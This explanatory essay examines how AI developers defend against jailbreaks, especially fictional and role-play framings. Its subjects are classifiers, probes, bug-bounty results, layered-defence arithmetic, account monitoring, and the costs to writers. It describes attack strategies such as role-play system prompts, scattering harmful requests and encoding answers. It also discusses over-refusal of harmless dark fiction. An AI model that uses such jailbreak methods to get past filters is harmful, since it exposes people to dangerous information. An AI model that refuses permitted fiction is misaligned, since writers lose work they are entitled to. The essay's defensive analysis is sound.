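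The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. On synthetic jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The small increase in refusals depends on the narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the prototype's broader rules, it flagged about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

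In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a system of this kind answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

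Anthropic lists role-play scenarios, often placed in the system prompt, among the most successful strategies in the challenge. It gives no separate success rate for them, and successful entrants may have combined them with other methods. Role play evidently still had some use against a filter trained on jailbreak-style examples. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they could check with an automatic grader whether an answer had enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying it, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

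### Judging the whole exchange

Further testing exposed a weakness in screening prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others that disguised the answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Coded language has many innocent uses in fiction, and a classifier that processes only the answer cannot determine what a code word stands for.

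These attacks also make the model less competent. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on difficult science questions when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The large gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

They responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, the researchers had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable from the smaller classifier, because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

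The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a formula applied to activations that the chat model already computes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It is closely related to the projections used to measure personas, except that its direction is learned in training. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small external classifier needs about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

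Training a probe on stories presents a particular difficulty. The label applies to the whole exchange, but a poisoning scene may be harmless for three pages and dangerous for one sentence. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to treat the soup course as suspicious. The researchers first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word cannot trigger it. They then weight the training penalty at each position t by

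wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(z)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. A positive score means the probe considers the text more likely harmful than not. Suppose three passages score −3, −3 and 2. Their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so nearly all of the penalty depends on the third passage, and the probe can call the first two harmless at almost no cost. If the whole scene is in fact harmless, the same weighting punishes the false alarm heavily.

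When the probe's score is high enough, an exchange classifier also checks the text, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system increases computation by roughly 1%.

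The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
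| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is certain, but the security gain is less so because the counts are so small. If the first and last designs were equally easy to break, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the last one about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through.

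The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop, relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own rebuilt version of the older design.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the design with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that produces no universal jailbreak therefore shows that the system is hard to break for the people who took part.

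According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for a dangerous topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's screens for signs of a jailbreak attempt. A topic filter has an advantage against fictional jailbreaks, since a story about making a pathogen is still about biology, but it would also send many harmless stories to the second stage.

### The arithmetic of layers

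Suppose 20% of attacks get past the model's training, and 5% of those also get past the filter. The share that succeeds is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

or 1%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 beat the model and 10 of these beat the filter too.

The 5% must come from attacks that have already beaten the model. A filter that misses 5% of all attacks may miss many more of these, because whatever misled the model may mislead the filter as well. Suppose one kind of story always defeats both layers and makes up a share f of all attacks. If 20% of attacks still beat the model overall, and the filter still misses 5% of the others, the share that succeeds is

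f + 0.05 × (0.20 − f) = 0.01 + 0.95f

When f is 5%, the success rate is 5.75%, almost six times the original figure. When f is 20%, every attack that beats the model is a story of this kind, so the filter stops none of them and the success rate is 20%. These rates are averages over all attackers, but a person who knows the story succeeds every time until the company fixes the weakness.

Sharma and colleagues give real figures for each layer, based on a sample of attempts from the prototype's bounty programme. The attempts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The prompt classifier thus let through about one in seven of the attacks that beat the model, and the answer classifier let through a quarter of what remained. Multiplying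 the success rates of layers tested separately would have been misleading here, since each layer faced only the attacks that the others had failed to stop. (The starting figure is low because many participants had watered down the questions to get past the filters.)

Layers of defense work best when they fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by comparing how their detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's ranking differed more from an external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings differed from each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. They chose the weights that performed best on these same exchanges, so the results somewhat overstate how well all the combinations work. The probe may help because it uses the chat model's internal state, while the external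 classifier uses only the text.

### Screening the reasoning and watching accounts

Timm and colleagues recommend that companies screen a model's written reasoning as well as its prompts and answers, using either the text of the reasoning or the model's activations. They compare this to designing a plane that can land safely after one engine fails.

Some models have produced reasoning that such a screen could use. Kimi K3 usually identified the synthetic-data jailbreak as a jailbreak, and the models that Yong and Bach studied often recognised a request as harmful before excusing it. A monitor could block the answer at that point, whatever the model then decided. It would be less useful when the reasoning is brief or accepts the story, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparently did. A model planning a murder scene for a genuine novel will also write about murder, so the monitor has to distinguish plotting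 the scene from working out a real method.

Companies can also look for patterns across a user's conversations. Someone who adapts a story after each refusal builds up a record of blocked attempts, even if every version looks innocent by itself. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company suspends the account after ten failures, the chance falls to about 10%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may require a new phone number or payment card.

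This kind of monitoring requires a company to keep records. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps customer data from the model for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that the policy has lost it some goodwill with customers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), by Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute, reported automated universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers and recommended monitoring across many interactions as a defence. The team used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and it expects that the companies would have banned ordinary accounts after repeated flags.

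### Subjects and models without filters

A classifier covers only the subjects in its rules, and companies have written rules mainly for weapons and cyberattacks. Even within those fields, coverage is uneven, as FAR.AI's audit showed. Anthropic lists what Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers leave out, including fraud without a technical element, cheating in games and general financial crime. Separate classifiers cover some of these subjects, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. An ordinary household poison might fall outside rules written for chemical weapons, and then only the model's training would stop it from giving the dose in a thriller.

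Filters are also harder to write for text that is harmful in itself than for dangerous instructions. A classifier can check a poisoning scene for quantities and procedures, but a racist speech by a character in a novel may match a real one word for word. The two speeches differ in purpose and context, which a filter against fictional jailbreaks should ignore.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the developer's classifiers and probes, so its training is the only safeguard left. Training alone did not protect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused every plain harmful request in FAR.AI's test but almost always complied under attack. *Security Stress Test* points out that developers cannot patch released weights, so a jailbreak that works on them will keep working.

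### Narrow jailbreaks

Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why with a simplified example, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a process. If the process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker would get nearly all of them.

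A narrow jailbreak works for only one request or a few. It is much less dangerous when an attacker needs many answers, but someone who wants to poison a relative may need only one. Stories suit narrow attacks because a writer can build the plot around a single question. A company could therefore stop every universal jailbreak and still have a model that sometimes gives harmful information in a story.

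Universal jailbreaks have not disappeared either. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. FAR.AI's audit found none on the same model that July. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, or the institute's experts may have found a jailbreak that was not on FAR.AI's fixed list.

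A dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly about the difference between narrow and universal attacks. Three days after the model's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

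Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak and argued that it did not justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government described the source of the report as a highly credible partner. CNAS wrote in late June that the severity of the finding was still disputed. Anthropic and CNAS have since each proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks. Both scales use four criteria, including the range of requests a technique unlocks.

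The attack reportedly did not use a fictional framing. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report. By her account, the model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then did further work by hand. She considered this normal defensive use.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

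## What the defences cost writers and role-play users

Safeguards can make a model less useful to writers in two ways. The model may refuse a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. It may also write the scene but make the villain too mild or too crude to be convincing. Refusals are fairly easy to count, but someone has to read the scene to notice an unconvincing villain.

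### Refusals of harmless fiction

A low overall refusal rate can hide frequent refusals for a small group of users. The Anthropic classifier system that uses the least compute refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, but that figure is an average over all users. Suppose one message in 500 asks for a dark scene in a novel, and a filter refuses a tenth of those. These refusals would make up only 0.02% of all traffic, but a thriller writer who asked for 50 such scenes would be refused about five times.

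To measure how much the defences hinder writers and role-play users, researchers would have to report results for dark but harmless fiction separately. They could write each request in two versions, one that asks for a murder at dinner and another that also asks for a real poison and its dose. A model is too cautious if it refuses both and unsafe if it fully answers both. The grader would also need to credit a scene that leaves the poison unnamed, since that is often the best reply to the second version.

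Researchers don't always agree on which refusals are mistakes. A screenwriter might also dispute Han and colleagues' view that a model should refuse to write a con artist's phone call. Published over-refusal rates therefore depend on the grader's standard, as attack success rates do.

Refusals and warnings affect role-play users differently from novelists. A novelist can cut a warning or rewrite a weak line before anyone else reads it. A player in an interactive story sees the villain's reply as the model writes it, so a warning interrupts the game. The company that built the game can't edit each reply before the player sees it.

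### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play immoral characters convincingly. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses scenes from an existing collection, many of them from well-known novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled each character's personality traits and placed the character on one of four levels:

- **Moral paragons** are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
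- **Flawed-but-good characters** mean well but may use questionable methods.
- **Egoists** put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
- **Villains** actively try to hurt people or cause chaos, like the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon.

Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 character portrayals in the full dataset, so the researchers built a balanced test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level. They gave each model a description of the character and the scene, told it to perform as an expert actor, and had it continue the story. Their main ranking has 18 entries from 15 models, because three models appear both with and without reasoning. It includes Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, all of which now have successors.

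Language models graded the results for fidelity, meaning how well a character's words, actions and thoughts fit the listed traits. The graders gave each inconsistency a severity from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated

S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

where D is the sum of the severities, Dₘ is the highest single severity and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of a slip in a longer dialogue.

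In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. In the version by GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, she lost 4 points for a reckless provocation. In the version by Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning, she lost 5 points for revealing vital information for little in return and 3 for snarling with rage. If Maeve spoke five times in each version, she would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.75 = 3.35 in GLM's and 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 in Claude's.

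The researchers tested two wordings of the instruction. In the third-person version the model plays the role of a character, and in the first-person version it is told that it is the character. The table gives the average fidelity scores.

| Characters | Third-person instruction | First-person instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.19 | 3.13 |
| Flawed but good | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Egoists | 2.68 | 2.71 |
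| Villains | 2.60 | 2.61 |

With the third-person instruction, fidelity falls by 0.59 from paragons to villains, and 0.42 of that drop comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The decline is consistent but not enormous. Each extra point of severity for inconsistency lowers a character's score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the average villain has about one more point of inconsistency than the average paragon. Length could also contribute, since a character who speaks four fewer times scores 0.6 lower.

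### Safety training or another weakness

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which they argue teaches models to be honest and considerate and so conflicts with playing someone deceitful and selfish. The villain traits with the highest average penalties were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. They also note that Claude models did well in a public ranking of general chatbots but ranked only 10th to 16th at playing villains.

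The Maeve scene fits this explanation. Claude replaced a contest of wits with a shouting match. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than ordinary aggression. If so, a model might write a scheming villain as openly aggressive because it has learned to avoid deceptive language.

The position of the steepest drop in fidelity also suggests that models have more trouble playing manipulative characters than cruel ones. The drop comes between the flawed-but-good characters, only six of whom are labelled manipulative, and the egoists, 135 of whom are. From egoists to villains, the number of manipulative characters rises only to 154, while the number of cruel ones rises from 41 to 181, yet fidelity falls by only 0.08.

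But scheming may simply be harder to write. To write a good deception, a writer has to track what the schemer wants, what she pretends to want and what her victim believes, and show the reader the difference. A model could fail at this even without safety training.

Some of the study's results favour this second explanation. Loyalty, which safety training has no obvious reason to suppress, drew a higher average penalty than manipulativeness at every level where both traits occur. Even loyal paragons drew a penalty of 3.43, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains. Perhaps loyalty is difficult because it depends on a shared history that a short description leaves out.

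Individual villains with similar traits also gave very different results. The labels for Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* both include malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative. Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89. These are two extreme cases the researchers picked from 200, but they show that a list of bad traits doesn't determine how hard a character is to play.

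The evidence that easily jailbroken models play villains better is weak, although they should if strict safety training were the main reason models play villains badly. In the MMJailBench comparison, a fictional story worked about five times as often on Grok 4 Fast as on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet without reasoning, Grok's fidelity fell by 0.72 from paragons to villains and Claude's by 0.64. With reasoning, Grok's fell by 0.75 and Claude's by 0.81. Claude played villains slightly better in both settings. Qwen3-Max, which came last in the villain ranking, was the model most vulnerable to Bisconti and colleagues' cyberpunk stories.

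Reasoning made little difference either. Across seven models tested in both modes, the average villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. Three of the models improved and four got worse. Reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers to the synthetic-data jailbreak on several models, so whatever helps a model recognise an attack does not seem to have much effect on how well it plays villains.

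Yi and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, which would be the most direct test of its effect. A pretrained model would be a poor comparison because it does not follow acting instructions reliably. Researchers could instead train two copies of a model identically, except that only one receives safety data, and have both play the same characters. If, for example, the score of the copy without safety data fell from 3.2 on paragons to 2.9 on villains, and the other copy's score fell from 3.2 to 2.6, safety training would account for half of the safety-trained copy's decline.

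The test should also include good characters who deceive people, such as an undercover detective. If both copies played her badly, the main difficulty would be writing deception. Human readers should check the scores as well, because the graders are safety-trained models and may misjudge villains for the same reason that other models play them badly.

The closest existing evidence, from Li and colleagues' persona training, suggests that a developer can add a good deal of protection without making role-play worse in general, but the effect on how well models play villains is still unknown.

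### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI and Anthropic approach fiction differently. OpenAI mostly ranks rules by who may change them. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which organises the rules around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with the previous one and found the red lines and the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

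In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. A request for weapon instructions inside a story can meet all three conditions. For most other requests, they want Claude to weigh the circumstances. They write that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and that the risks of too much caution are just as real as the risks of harm.

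Askell and Carlsmith also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to refuse every murderer character might learn to be evasive with writers generally, though they do not use that example.

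**Dark themes.** OpenAI's published rules allow gore and erotica in some artistic contexts. In October 2026, Anthropic banned sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the policy exempts "dark creative themes", so a user may still write a torture scene. The exemption concerns how people treat Claude and does not oblige Claude to write whatever they ask for. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, so a request for a horror story that suits an adult may be answered differently when it comes from a teenager's account.

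**Personas set by operators.** A company that builds a game on either developer's model can give it a character. OpenAI explained in 2025 that developers and users can override its models' defaults but not the root-level rules, which rank above everyone's instructions. A game company can therefore replace a cheerful assistant with a sinister innkeeper, but the innkeeper must still follow those rules. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect an operator's reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification, and that should cover the innkeeper too.

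Anthropic allows Claude to play an AI persona with another identity. Even then, *Claude's Constitution*, as *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* quotes it, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. So if a player's knight asks the innkeeper whether he is a man or a ghost, the model can answer in character, but if the player stops and asks whether a real person is typing, it should break character and tell the truth.

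Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic calls statements made while playing a character, such as a villain's lies, "performative assertions". He treats them as an exception to the usual duty not to say false things. On this view, honesty gives Claude no reason to make Maeve a bad liar, even if training for honesty makes her one.

OpenAI's October rules also limit what an AI agent may treat as fictional. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like part of a simulation. A model can write a scene in which a character burns down an archive, but an agent with access to someone's computer should not delete real files just because the task calls them the archive.

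Anthropic has also given some Claude models a way to end a conversation. In August 2025 it described this as a last resort after several refusals and attempts to change the subject had failed. Goa reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often the models do this. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often, if ever, it interrupts legitimate dark role-play.

OpenAI bans actionable steps for harmful activities in any context, so a novelist who wants a poison's real dose gets the same answer as anyone else. Anthropic generally prefers that its models use judgment, which leaves them more room to consider how severe the harm could be and how much the detail would add. But its classifiers block instructions for certain weapons whatever the chat model decides. For an ordinary household poison, the two companies' models might give the same answer for different reasons, or one might give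 more detail than the other.

### A murder scene without a method

Fiction has good reason to portray evil convincingly. Readers learn little about cruelty from a villain who announces it, and a story whose murderer is obviously a fool makes murder look easy to avoid. Yi and colleagues add that models unable to portray bad behaviour would be less useful in art, education and social science. For example, a training exercise about abusive relationships needs an abuser who seems charming at first. Developers who soften every such character may not protect anyone by doing so.

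The case against usable instructions is just as strong. Calling a dose fictional doesn't make it less accurate or limit who can use it, and even an honest novelist may publish the text.

The dinner-party murder can satisfy both arguments:

> Nora had cooked the dish he always asked for. She filled his glass before her own and let him talk about the house, and how he would have the orchard out by spring.
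>
> "You've hardly eaten," he said.
>
> "I had something earlier." She straightened his fork.
>
> He drank. She watched the level in the glass the way she used to watch the clock in his study, when she was nine and could not leave until he said so.
>
> "You were always a good girl," he told her.
>
> "Yes," said Nora. "You always told me that."
>
> He reached for the bottle, missed it, and laughed. Nora laughed too, and moved the telephone to the sideboard.

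The scene does not name a poison, quantity or source, so it would give a poisoner no practical help, and refusing to write it would deprive the novelist of it without making anyone safer. Its menace comes from Nora's good manners, the hint of an old grievance and the telephone, so naming a real substance would make the scene more dangerous without making her more frightening.

Nora is also the sort of character that is difficult for models to write. She is patient and deceitful, so the scene would fail if she snarled at her uncle as Claude's Maeve snarled at her rival. To improve her, a developer would have to make the model better at subtext, which doesn't require relaxing the rules on poisons.

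Some plots need technical facts. In a detective story, the solution may depend on how quickly a poison acts, and readers may feel cheated if the author made it up. The novelist can invent a substance and state its properties early, or use the kind of general overview that OpenAI's rules permit. If she wants complete accuracy, she will have to look elsewhere, which is a real drawback, though a small one for most books.

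The two arguments are much harder to reconcile when the villain does harm by talking. A con artist's phone call is convincing because of how he wins the victim's trust, and a fraudster could read the same lines to a real victim. Cutting the persuasion would remove most of this scene, whereas leaving out a dose barely changes Nora's. The model could show only fragments of the call, or tell it through the victim's growing unease. That would suit some films, but in others the audience has to hear the whole call and believe it too.
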